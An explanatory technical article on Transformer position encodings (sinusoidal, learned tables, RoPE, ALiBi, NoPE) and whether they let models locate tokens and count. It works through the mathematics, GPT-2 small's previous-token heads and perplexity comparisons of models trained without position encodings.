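# Can Transformer Position Encodings Track Token Positions and Count Exactly?

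## How a Transformer is told where each token is

A Transformer is a neural network that processes every item of a sequence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and almost all large language models descend from that design. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, so the order of computation followed the order of the words. A Transformer does not process words in order, so it needs a position encoding, which is any vector or rule that gives the network information about where the items of its input are. Some encodings mark each item's absolute position, while others use only the distance between two items. How exactly a trained model can use this information to locate an item, measure a gap or count is a separate question.

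### Tokens, attention and the causal mask

A Transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts (512 of them in the original model), so an input of *n* tokens becomes *n* vectors. Each layer in a stack then computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. The running vector for each token, called the residual stream, passes through the whole stack. Within the layers, attention moves information between tokens, while feed-forward networks transform each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position.

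An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key gives a score for how much *j* matters to *i*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights:

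$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product of two random vectors with $d_k$ entries has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the same operation is $\mathrm{Attn}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model.

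Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. During training, the input also contains the token being predicted, so a causal mask prevents the model from attending to it. The mask sets the score to −∞ whenever *j* comes later than *i*. Since the exponential of −∞ is zero, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

### Why attention alone loses word order

The letters *i* and *j* in the formula are only labels, and the scores depend on content. Suppose a model has neither a mask nor a position encoding, and someone shuffles its input. If *P* is the permutation matrix that does the shuffling, the input *X* becomes *PX*, and the queries, keys and values become *PQ*, *PK* and *PV*. The softmax works along each row and treats all entries of the row alike, so both permutations pass through it. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

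$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)P^\top P\,V=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

Shuffling the input only shuffles the output. The feed-forward networks treat every position identically, so the same holds for the whole stack. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write that such a model would perceive texts as "bags of words". They use the term permutation invariant, though strictly the equation shows equivariance, which means the outputs move along with the inputs.

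Raschka (2026), in *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*, gives the example of "The red fox jumps over the gray fox" and "The gray fox jumps over the red fox". If each word is one token, both sentences contain the same eight tokens. Without a mask or a position encoding, "red" ends up with the same vector in both sentences, and the two "fox" tokens within each sentence have identical vectors. The output therefore cannot show which fox jumped. A causal mask gives the model some order information even without a position encoding, because each token attends to a different set of preceding tokens.

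### The main schemes

The most direct scheme is the learned absolute encoding, a table with one trained vector $p_i$ for each position *i* in the sequence. The model adds this vector to the token's own vector $e_i$ before the first layer, so $x_i=e_i+p_i$. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a table of 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers each, so it cannot process a 1,025th token. The sum mixes content and position, but the query is a linear function of it, $q_i=e_iW_Q+p_iW_Q$, so a head can learn to respond to either part. Any resemblance between neighbouring rows of the table has to come from training.

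Sinusoidal encoding, the choice of the original Transformer, computes the vector from a formula. For a vector of width *d* and each pair of entries *r*,

$$PE(i,2r)=\sin(i\,\theta_r),\qquad PE(i,2r+1)=\cos(i\,\theta_r),\qquad \theta_r=10000^{-2r/d}.$$

Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, compares each sine-cosine pair to a clock hand. A vector of width eight has four hands, which advance by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. At index 6 the fastest hand has almost completed a turn (6 of 6.28 radians), so it is close to its position at index 0. The next hand has moved 0.6 radians, which is enough to separate the two indices. A shift of *k* tokens turns each hand through the fixed angle $k\theta_r$ wherever it starts, so the code for index *i + k* is a linear function of the code for index *i*. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for a model to learn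 attention by relative position. They also tried a learned table and got nearly identical translation results, but they kept the sinusoids because these might extrapolate to longer sequences.

RoPE, the rotary encoding, moves the clocks inside attention and adds nothing to the token's vector. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's index. With *R(φ)* for a rotation by the angle *φ*, the contribution of one pair to the score between a query at index *m* and a key at index *n* is

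$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^\top\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k,$$

because the transpose of a rotation undoes it, and only the difference of the two angles remains. Each rotated vector depends on its absolute index, but the score depends on position only through the offset *n − m*, the distance between the two tokens. RoPE leaves the values unrotated, so it affects where a head attends and puts no mark on what the head brings back. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, point to a consequence. If an input repeats a single token and contains nothing else, all the values are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, and RoPE cannot set one copy apart from another.

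Two further schemes add a number to the score. T5, a Google model of 2020, learns one number per head for each range, or bucket, of distances:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+b_{\mathrm{bucket}(j-i)}$$

Short distances get narrow buckets, and longer ones share wider buckets with roughly logarithmic spacing. ALiBi instead subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance, $m_h|i-j|$, with a different fixed slope $m_h$ for each head *h*. A head with slope 0.5 subtracts 5 from the score of a token ten places back, which divides that token's weight by about 150 before normalization.

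NoPE is the name for a Transformer with no position encoding at all. Whatever order information it has comes from the causal mask.

### What current models use

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) call RoPE the most used scheme in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*. Li surveyed designs published up to August 2026 and finds that open language models have concentrated on RoPE since 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same main families.

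| Scheme | Where position enters | What it supplies | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | added to the token's vector | index | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Sinusoidal | added to the token's vector | index, with offsets as fixed rotations | original Transformer |
| T5 bias | added to the attention score | range of offsets | T5 |
| ALiBi | subtracted from the attention score | offset | BLOOM, MPT |
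| RoPE | rotates queries and keys | offset | PaLM, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma |
| NoPE | nowhere | nothing beyond the mask | Kimi K3, with recurrent layers |

Models implement RoPE in different ways. Llama 3 raised the constant 10,000 in the frequencies to 500,000, which slows most of the rotations, and GLM-5 rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions that it uses for queries and keys. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is the first frontier-level model with NoPE in every layer, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Unlike a plain Transformer, it gets the order of tokens from a recurrent state, which passes from token to token and fades as it goes in 69 of the model's 93 layers. The developers of some closed models, including GPT-4, have not published their position encoding schemes.

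Much of the experimental work on exact positions is on learned and sinusoidal encodings, in GPT-2 and in small models trained for the purpose. The results do not automatically apply to RoPE, because RoPE never adds a position index to the token's vector.

### Four tasks that look alike

If we number the tokens of "The red fox jumps over the gray fox" from 0, the final "fox" has index 7.

To name the index of "gray", which is 6, the model has to represent the index in some form at that token and turn it into a number word. To fetch the token two places before "gray", which is "over", the model needs only an attention score that peaks at a distance of two. This task requires no index and doesn't output a number. The sequence length, 8, depends on the whole input, and under a causal mask only the last token can attend to all eight tokens. To count the two occurrences of "fox", the model has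 to match tokens by content and add up the matches.

Shuffling the eight tokens generally changes the index of "gray" and the token two places before it, but the length is still 8 and "fox" still appears twice. A perfect position encoding therefore might not make counting occurrences any easier. Chang and Bisk trained models to keep a running count by outputting, at each token, how many copies of that token had appeared so far. For "fox", the right outputs would be 1 at index 2 and 2 at index 7. A running count depends on which tokens came earlier, which the causal mask supplies, but not on any index.

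When an input repeats a single token, the running count always equals the index plus one, so a model that has only learned to convert indices into numbers scores perfectly on counting. Chang and Bisk had some models start counting from an arbitrary number, partly to block this shortcut. They define counting as the ability to map a number word to the size of a set with that many items, which requires more than reciting number words in order.

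### Tokens are not characters

Position encodings advance once per token, and a token is usually longer than a character. Phuong and Hutter use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence has 36 characters but 7 words. The subword tokens that models use in practice are mostly between a character and a word in length. The model receives an ID number for each token, and this number doesn't encode the token's spelling. For example, "fox" is number 2 in Raschka's toy vocabulary.

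Counting letters is thus a further task. The fox sentence contains the letter o three times. To count them, a model must know from its training data how words like "fox" and "over" are spelled, find the o in each, and add across three tokens. Position encodings don't help with the spelling. Counting words can also depend on learned knowledge, because "The" and "the" are separate entries in the toy vocabulary, numbers 0 and 6. If capitals do not matter, the word appears twice, and the model must have learned that the two entries are the same word.

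### Inputs longer than the training data

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Chang and Bisk note that "length" can mean the number of tokens, the depth of a recursion or the number of steps in a deduction, depending on the field. Even for plain token sequences, longer inputs are new in several ways at once. Suppose a model has learned to count up to 50 items and is tested on 51 to 100. The position codes past 50 have had no training, a number word such as "73" may never have been a correct answer, and no training example contained a quantity of that size. We can't tell from a wrong answer which of these caused it, so an experiment has to hold some of them fixed. A model that accepts a long input may also still fail on it. Li distinguishes the length that a configuration allows, the length at which the code runs and the length over which the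 model still works.

When a model fails at one of the position tasks, the encoding may lack exact position information, the model may be unable to read the information that is there, or it may be able to read it only at the lengths that occurred in training. T5's buckets are an example of the first case. Two long distances in the same bucket add the same number to the attention score, so training cannot teach the model to distinguish them using that number alone.

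Position information is present but unreadable if the codes for two indices differ by too little for the attention weights or feed-forward networks to act on. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. If the probe recovers the index at tokens where the model's answer is wrong, the fault lies in how the model uses its vectors, and a new encoding may not fix it.

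A model that uses sinusoidal position encodings and was trained on sequences of up to 500 tokens can still compute the code for index 5,000, because the formula has no upper limit. But training never adjusted the weights that act on the code for such values, so only an experiment can show whether they still work there.

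## How well position codes separate neighbouring positions

Sinusoidal and learned absolute encodings give every index its own vector, but distinct vectors are not enough for a Transformer to locate each token exactly. An attention head compares vectors through dot products, so the correct index must score clearly higher than its neighbours. That difference must also remain after the model adds each code to a token vector and rescales the sum.

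### Whether the codes are distinct

Sinusoidal codes are distinct at any length. The fastest sine-cosine pair advances by one radian per token, so two different positions could share a code only if the number of tokens between them were a whole multiple of 2π, which is impossible because π is irrational. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) relies on the same fact for RoPE, and adds that whole numbers of radians come arbitrarily close to full turns. The codes from a single pair therefore have no minimum separation.

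A learned table has no such guarantee, so its rows have to be measured. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression to predict the index from the position vector, using 512 positions and testing on held-out vectors. The average error was 0.0 positions for sinusoidal codes, 1.03 for GPT-2's table, 6.06 for RoBERTa's and 34.14 for BERT's. RoBERTa and BERT learn by filling in masked words from the text on both sides, and Wang and Chen suspect that such models only need to know roughly which tokens are nearby. They also trained a classifier to judge which of two vectors has the later index. GPT-2's table had the lowest error rate on this task, at 1.56%, compared with 5.08% for sinusoidal codes.

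The perfect score for sinusoids is only weak evidence that exact positions can be recovered inside a model. Over 512 positions, the slowest sine entries grow almost linearly, by about 0.0001 per token, so a regression on clean codes can recover the index almost directly from them. Inside a model, these entries also contain part of a token vector, and a change of 0.0001 is enough to shift the estimate by one position. GPT-2's error of one position is also uncertain, because each regression had only about 410 training points for 768 inputs.

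### Similarity as a sum of cosines

The dot product of two sinusoidal codes has a simple form. For one pair with frequency θ, the codes of indices *i* and *j* contribute

$$\sin(i\theta)\sin(j\theta)+\cos(i\theta)\cos(j\theta)=\cos\big((i-j)\theta\big),$$

and adding up the *d*/2 pairs gives

$$p_i\cdot p_j=\sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1}\cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_r\big).$$

*TENER* (2019), which adapts the Transformer to finding names in text, contains this proof and uses it to show that the dot product depends only on the distance between the indices, and that it is the same in both directions because cos(−x) = cos(x). At distance zero every cosine is 1, so every code has the same squared length, *d*/2.

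With 512 dimensions there are 256 pairs, whose periods run from 6.28 tokens to about 60,000. Dividing the sum by 256 gives a similarity of 1 at distance 0, 0.973 at distance 1, 0.679 at distance 10 and 0.437 at distance 100. Neighbours are so similar because most pairs hardly rotate in one step. Half of them turn by 0.01 radians or less, which gives each a cosine above 0.9999.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares the frequencies to binary digits, where the low digits flip often and the high digits rarely. Two binary numbers are different even if only their last digits disagree. But a dot product of two position codes gives every frequency pair equal weight, so agreement in the many slow pairs nearly hides the disagreement in the few fast ones.

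To see what this means for attention, scale the codes to unit length and let the head multiply the similarity by a number β before the softmax. The right position competes mainly with its two neighbours, so its weight is about

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1}{1+2e^{-\beta(1-0.973)}}.$$

At β = 10, each neighbour gets 76% as much weight as the correct position. Putting 99% of the weight on the correct position requires $2e^{-0.0269\beta}$ to fall to 1/99, which gives β = ln(198)/0.0269 ≈ 196.

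A trained head can reach a β this large, because β grows with the size of the query and key matrices. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proves that, with RoPE and any fixed maximum sequence length, the weight on a chosen offset approaches 1 as the queries and keys get longer. But a multiplier of 200 also multiplies every other contribution to the score, including errors.

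### Fast frequencies and near-repeats

A head can weight some frequencies more than others. Each head of the original Transformer works with 64 dimensions, enough for 32 pairs, and its trained matrices could select the fastest 32. The table gives the similarity for that choice and for a head that uses only the fastest pair.

| Distance | All 256 pairs | Fastest 32 pairs | Fastest pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
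| 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.68 | −0.09 | −0.84 |
| 44 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Using only the fastest 32 pairs makes the gap between a position and its neighbour seven times as wide and lowers the multiplier for 99% from 196 to about 27. The fastest pair alone gives the widest gap, but 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns (43.98), so positions 44 apart have a similarity of 0.9998. Favouring the right token by 99 to 1 over a token 44 places away would take a multiplier of about 30,000. Positions 710 apart are even harder to separate, since 710 radians is 113 turns plus 0.00006 radians.

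Combining frequencies removes these near-repeats at ordinary lengths, because the pairs complete their turns at different distances. The second-fastest pair advances 0.965 radians per token, and its similarity at distance 44 is only 0.03. But a head that fills all 64 dimensions with position has no room left for matching content, and one that keeps only a few fast pairs brings the near-repeats back.

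*Rethinking Positional Encoding* (2021) gives a formula for how the similarity peak sharpens. If the frequencies follow a Gaussian distribution with spread σ, the similarity at distance Δ is proportional to $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\Delta^2}$, so doubling σ halves the width of the peak. The formula has no near-repeats because it assumes an unlimited number of frequencies.

The same choice arises in models with RoPE, since their scores also contain cosines of distance times frequency. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* found that most of the length of Gemma 7B's query and key vectors is in the slow frequencies, where position disturbs content matching least. Heads that attend purely by position, for instance always to the preceding token, relied instead on the fastest frequencies. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports a similar split in a small task where a model has to say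 whether a marked token lies inside a window. Narrow windows called for high frequencies and broad windows for low ones. *FASA* (2026) treats this division of roles among frequencies as established.

Ordinary text prediction is not very sensitive to the fastest frequencies. The Gemma study also trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, some without the fastest quarter of RoPE's frequencies. In those models, the fastest remaining pair turned by only about 0.1 radians per token. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.459 without the removed frequencies and 4.463 with them on the Wiki dataset, and 6.468 without and 6.443 with them on a second dataset. A good perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model can sharply distinguish neighbouring positions, although the models may have compensated with larger multipliers or with order information from the causal mask.

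### Moving a code by a fixed offset

The case in favour of sinusoids rests on what happens when the model shifts a code. For one pair, the angle-sum formulas give

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin((i+k)\theta)\\ \cos((i+k)\theta)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos k\theta&\sin k\theta\\-\sin k\theta&\cos k\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin i\theta\\ \cos i\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix depends on the offset *k* but not on the index *i*. For the pair with θ = 0.1, the token "gray" at index 6 of the fox sentence has the code (sin 0.6, cos 0.6) = (0.565, 0.825). For *k* = −2, the matrix has rows (0.980, −0.199) and (0.199, 0.980). Multiplying it by the code gives (0.389, 0.921), which is the code of "over" at index 4. The same matrix turns the code of index 506 into that of index 504.

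A head can build this matrix into its query weights, with one block for each frequency. Its score is then a sum of cosines of (*i* − 2 − *j*)θ, which peaks at *j* = *i* − 2 for every *i*. This also solves the problem of direction, because the score two places back now differs from the score two places ahead.

Whether training finds such matrices is a separate question. *TENER* put a random matrix between the two codes, as an untrained head does, and the smooth dependence on distance disappeared. A matrix preserves that dependence only if it treats each frequency separately and only rotates and scales each sine-cosine pair. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), a survey, likewise notes that projection into queries and keys destroys both the dependence on distance alone and the symmetry. Training starts from random matrices, so the *TENER* experiment shows that a head has to learn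 this structure, but not whether it does.

*TENER* replaced the added codes with sinusoids of the signed distance inside the attention score, so the model no longer had to learn to work out that distance. On Weibo, a Chinese social media dataset with only 1,400 training sentences, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) rose from 46.4 to 57.4. Dropping the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which amounts to using a larger multiplier, raised it to 58.2. On English news, F1 rose from 89.6 to 91.1 before that second change. A dataset of Chinese résumés with 3,800 training sentences gained only 0.6 points, so a shortage of training data can't explain the whole pattern.

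### Adding the token vector and normalizing

So far the scores have contained position codes and nothing else. Once the token vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ are included, the dot product has four terms, as *Momentum Attention* (2026) sets out:

$$(e_i+p_i)\cdot(e_j+p_j)=e_i\cdot e_j+e_i\cdot p_j+p_i\cdot e_j+p_i\cdot p_j.$$

Only the last term depends on distance alone. In units where a code's dot product with itself is 1, that term is 0.027 lower for a neighbour than for the right token. If the terms containing $e_j$ add up to over 0.027 more for the neighbour than for the right token, the neighbour gets the higher score. A larger β does not help, because it multiplies all four terms. Query and key matrices that discard the directions carrying token content do help, but only if position and content lie in different directions.

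GPT-2 applies layer normalization before attention, which centres each vector and rescales it to a standard length. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, writes the result, up to constants, as the sum of token vector and position code divided by that sum's length. If token vectors are perpendicular to position codes and all codes have length *C*, the sum's length is $\sqrt{|e_j|^2+C^2}$, so the token's content reaches the head at the same scale in every position.

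Normalization divides the position part by a number that depends on the token. Suppose the right token's vector has length 1.1*C* and its neighbour's has length *C*. Normalization then multiplies the right token's position code by 0.673 and its neighbour's by 0.707. With equally weighted sinusoids, the right position scores 0.673 and the neighbour scores 0.707 × 0.973 = 0.688, which is higher. A 10% difference in the length of the two token vectors is therefore enough to reverse a 3% gap between the positions. Heads that use fast frequencies have a wider gap, so reversing it takes a much larger difference in length.

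### The shape of GPT-2's table

GPT-2's learned position vectors are highly regular. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variation among the 1,024 vectors, and in those directions the vectors trace a helix, except for index 0, which lies far off the curve. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found the pattern in the middle layers as well. The study averaged GPT-2's internal vectors at each index over 128 passages from books and projected the averages onto their six main directions of variation. The curve was visible in all 15 pairings of these directions, so it extends beyond three dimensions. LLaMa, which uses RoPE, showed only a tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, and the method cannot be used to determine whether RoPE or the accumulating context produces that shape.

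*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separated the average effect of position from the average effect of the text in GPT-2 and other trained models. The position part stayed smooth, curved and confined to a few dimensions through most layers, though it sometimes collapsed in the last few layers. It was also nearly perpendicular to the text part. The learned waves are more concentrated in the slow frequencies than the original sinusoids, which, by the reasoning above, makes neighbouring rows harder to separate.

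The table suits the operations that follow it in two ways. Gibson found that the largest cosine between any token vector and any position vector was 0.15, for a glitch token (a vocabulary entry that models handle erratically). The cross terms in the score are therefore small before any matrix is applied. He also found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, in all three sizes of GPT-2 that he plotted. Among vectors of equal length, each one has its largest dot product with itself, so a query that copies the code of index 300 scores highest at index 300.

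If position codes lie on a straight line, an attention head cannot single out a token in the middle of the text. Storing the index as a single growing number produces such a line, with codes $p_j=a+ju$ for two fixed vectors *a* and *u*. Any query *q* then gives the score $q\cdot a+j\,(q\cdot u)$, which is linear in *j* and therefore highest at one end of the text. The head could favour the earliest or latest tokens, but never single out the 37th of 100. If the codes lie on a circle, the score is a cosine, which can peak anywhere. A circle alone repeats after each turn, but the remaining directions of the helix distinguish one turn from another.

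Normalization makes the line worse at separating neighbours. Rescaling its points to a fixed length turns the line into an arc of less than half a circle, so 1,024 positions are on average at most 0.003 radians apart, and the similarity gap between neighbours is about 0.000005. A curve that winds around ten times in the same space puts neighbours 0.06 radians apart, with a gap of about 0.002. This gap is 400 times as large but still far smaller than the sinusoids' 0.027.

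Shifting is also easier on a curve that turns. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street derives which continuous families of linear maps can represent shifts, if shifting by *s* and then by *t* must equal shifting by *s + t*. The building blocks are rotations, exponential growth or decay, and shears. A shear moves the straight-line code (*i*, 1) to (*i + k*, 1), much as a sliding hockey puck changes position at constant velocity. Of these, only rotations leave every vector's length unchanged. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to classify encodings, with RoPE among the rotations and ALiBi arising from shear-like maps. Both works concern maps on queries and keys rather than a learned table. They suggest why a learned table would curl up if it had to support "two tokens back" at every index with vectors of roughly constant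 length, but nobody has shown that this is why GPT-2's table did.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* calculates how each head in GPT-2 small would spread its attention if every token had the same content. Of the twelve heads in the first layer, seven have a pattern that fades slowly with distance and two attend almost uniformly. The other three are local, and their pattern keeps its shape as the query moves along the text, as relative lookup requires. Even these local heads cover roughly the last five tokens and do not pick out a single one. Replacing each run of ten position vectors with its average hardly changes GPT-2 small's output, so fine differences between neighbouring position vectors seem to matter little. The later layers must therefore get the exact order of neighbouring tokens in some other way.

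## How models find the previous token

A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. At "gray" in the fox sentence, the head attends mostly to "the". Other parts of a model depend on this operation. Induction heads, for example, continue a phrase that appeared earlier in a text by finding an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token and copying it. This works only if each token's vector already contains information about the token before it, which previous-token heads supply.

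GPT-2 small tolerates blurring of its learned table of absolute position vectors. The head that finds the previous token therefore can't be using the simple design of taking the vector of index *i*, working out the exact vector of *i* − 1 and looking for a match. A forum post from August 2023 describes a series of interventions on the model that point to a different method.

### Blurring the position table

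GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head's name usually gives its layer and head numbers, counting from 0, so L4H11 is the last head of the fifth layer.

The first intervention replaces each row in the position table with the average of its run of neighbouring rows. Averaging over runs of 5, 10 or 20 rows leaves the output almost unchanged, but performance starts to break down at runs of 50 to 100. A row is at most 9.5 positions from the centre of its run in a run of 20, and at most 24.5 in a run of 50. The model therefore tolerates errors of about ten positions in the table and starts to fail somewhere above that.

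One test prompt asks the model many times to repeat a string exactly, and ends with the string "apple orange". GPT-2 small gives "apple" or a variant of it a probability above 99% as the first word of the reply. If the string is "orange apple", "orange" gets more than 99%. Both results hold after the averaging, even though it usually gives two neighbouring tokens identical position vectors. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also stay nearly the same.

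The causal mask is the other possible source of information about token order. A second intervention leaves the table intact but zeroes the attention from every fifth token to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts the attention pattern of L4H11, even though the intervention does not directly change layer 4. That head evidently depends on something that earlier heads write when they attend to the previous token.

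### Favouring later tokens and suppressing the current one

Heads attend to the previous token to varying degrees. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous token gets more weight on average than a token at any other distance. The ratio of a head's average weight at its second-strongest distance to that at its strongest measures how sharply it attends, with lower ratios being sharper. This ratio is 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6, 0.33 for both L3H3 and L2H2, and 0.43 for L6H8.

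The early heads, such as L2H2, reach their pattern in three steps:

1. The head gives nearby tokens a score that rises with their position, so later tokens score higher.
2. The causal mask removes every token after the current one.
3. The head gives a low score to any token whose vector resembles the current token's, which takes the current token out of the running.

The previous token is the best remaining candidate. If the score falls by *s* for each step back, the weights form a geometric series and the previous token gets a share of $1-e^{-s}$. A ratio of 0.33 corresponds to *s* = 1.1, which puts 67% of the weight on the previous token, 22% on the token before it and 7% on the one before that. For L4H11's ratio, *s* would have to be 4.6.

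A rising score separates neighbours much better than a peak does. Suppose the position codes lie on a circle and advance by ω radians per token. A query that points at the code of index *i* gives index *j* the score cos((*j* − *i*)ω), which is flat at its top, so neighbours there differ by only about ω²/2. A query along the circle's tangent at that code gives the score sin((*j* − *i*)ω), and neighbours near *i* differ by about ω. For a curve with ten turns over the table, this widens the gap from 0.002 to 0.061, so stray contributions from token content are less likely to reverse the order of the scores.

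The tangent score peaks a quarter of a turn ahead of the current token, so the method would fail without the causal mask. On a plain circle, the score would also favour some tokens more than half a turn back, which the helix's other directions or other parts of the score have to rule out.

L2H2 does not read the original table. Feeding the model the same token 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector in a given layer isolates the position signal in that layer. This signal depends on the index and barely on the choice of token. Like the table, it forms a helix, and in nearly the same three dimensions (the angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees), but the curve is different.

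The first layers could restore the detail that averaging removes. A head that attends evenly to the tokens so far computes a running mean of their position vectors, along with their content:

$$m_i=m_{i-1}+\frac{p_i-m_{i-1}}{i+1}.$$

Even if ten consecutive rows are identical, each new token moves the mean slightly closer to their shared value. The post on *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies six first-layer heads whose attention decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Each new token therefore replaces roughly a fiftieth of the mean, whether it is at index 90 or index 900. The interventions did not isolate this step, so this explanation is the most likely one but is not established.

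### How L4H11 combines the early heads

The raw scores of L4H11 rise distinctly at the previous token and, unlike those of the early heads, do not dip at the current one. A head can easily raise the score of a token that matches the current one, but it cannot compute from content which token comes just before the match. Information about the predecessor must therefore already be in the current token's vector. Six earlier heads with the dip (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) can supply it, and L4H11 turns their rough patterns into a sharp one.

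Another averaging experiment, this time on the accumulated position signal inside the model, supports this division of labour. Averaging in runs of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 does little damage. The account also explains why L4H11 is known to have trouble when two consecutive tokens are identical. The early heads suppress everything that resembles the current token, including the identical token just before it.

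A further test shows how L4H11 affects the model's predictions. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. The test edits L4H11's attention so that "pirate" receives the trace of "ninja" instead of "turtle", and doubles the head's output. The model then predicts "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, possibly because later layers also use the early heads' output directly.

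### How far the evidence reaches

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the model directly. They show that GPT-2 small can order neighbouring tokens without distinct rows in its position table. But they cover only one 12-layer model and a few prompts, and the attention patterns were compared mostly by eye. The blocking test also lacks a control. Cutting attention to the previous token removes everything those heads carry, including word content, so the test cannot isolate position information. The results come from a forum post, which has no formal review, so independent replication matters more than for a journal article.

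In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li Hengyu (2026) measured how closely the output of each earlier head matches what GPT-2's induction heads look for. L4H11 ranked first for all three induction heads tested, ahead of 59 other heads in two cases and 71 in the third. Li Hengyu also split each head's score matrix into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when the two tokens swap roles, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. Deleting the antisymmetric part from L4H11 raised the loss on a copying task by about 50%.

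The method does not carry over to every model. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a two-layer model whose previous-token head is in the first layer, so it has no earlier heads to build on. *Sparse attention 4* reports a toy model that cannot learn previous-token attention without position vectors. With them, training pushes the previous position's vector to one side and the other three positions' vectors to the opposite side, and the head attends more to tokens on the opposite side from its own.

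RoPE lets a head attend directly to the previous token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* shows that this works if all keys are the same vector and the query is that vector rotated by one token's angle. After RoPE rotates both, the query at position *i* lines up with the key at *i* − 1 and with no other nearby key. Gemma 7B has such a head in its first layer.

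A first-layer head in a NoPE model cannot pick out the previous token, because its scores depend only on content, so two copies of a word always get the same score. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) repeats this contrast between the schemes. The result applies to a single head and does not settle what several NoPE layers can do together.

Li Hengyu's comparison of seven models also found a difference between position schemes. In the three models with RoPE, the score matrices of the strongest previous-token heads are more rotation-like than those of most other heads in the same model (79th to 89th percentile). In three models with learned tables and one with ALiBi, they are less rotation-like than most (14th to 26th percentile). The two groups don't overlap, but with only seven models the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Li Hengyu attributes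 the difference to models with learned tables matching the vectors of adjacent positions. In GPT-2 small, the averaging experiment rules out a match on the original rows of the position table, though L4H11 could be matching the output of earlier heads.

### Models trained without any position encoding

If the causal mask supplies the fine order in GPT-2 small, a model without position encodings should still learn some of that order. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained without position encodings to models that differ only in their encoding. The table gives their perplexities, where lower is better. The first two columns are for causal language models, and the last is for a model that fills in masked words and has no causal mask.

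| Encoding | WikiText-103 (247M parameters) | The Pile (1.3B parameters) | Masked-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned absolute | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

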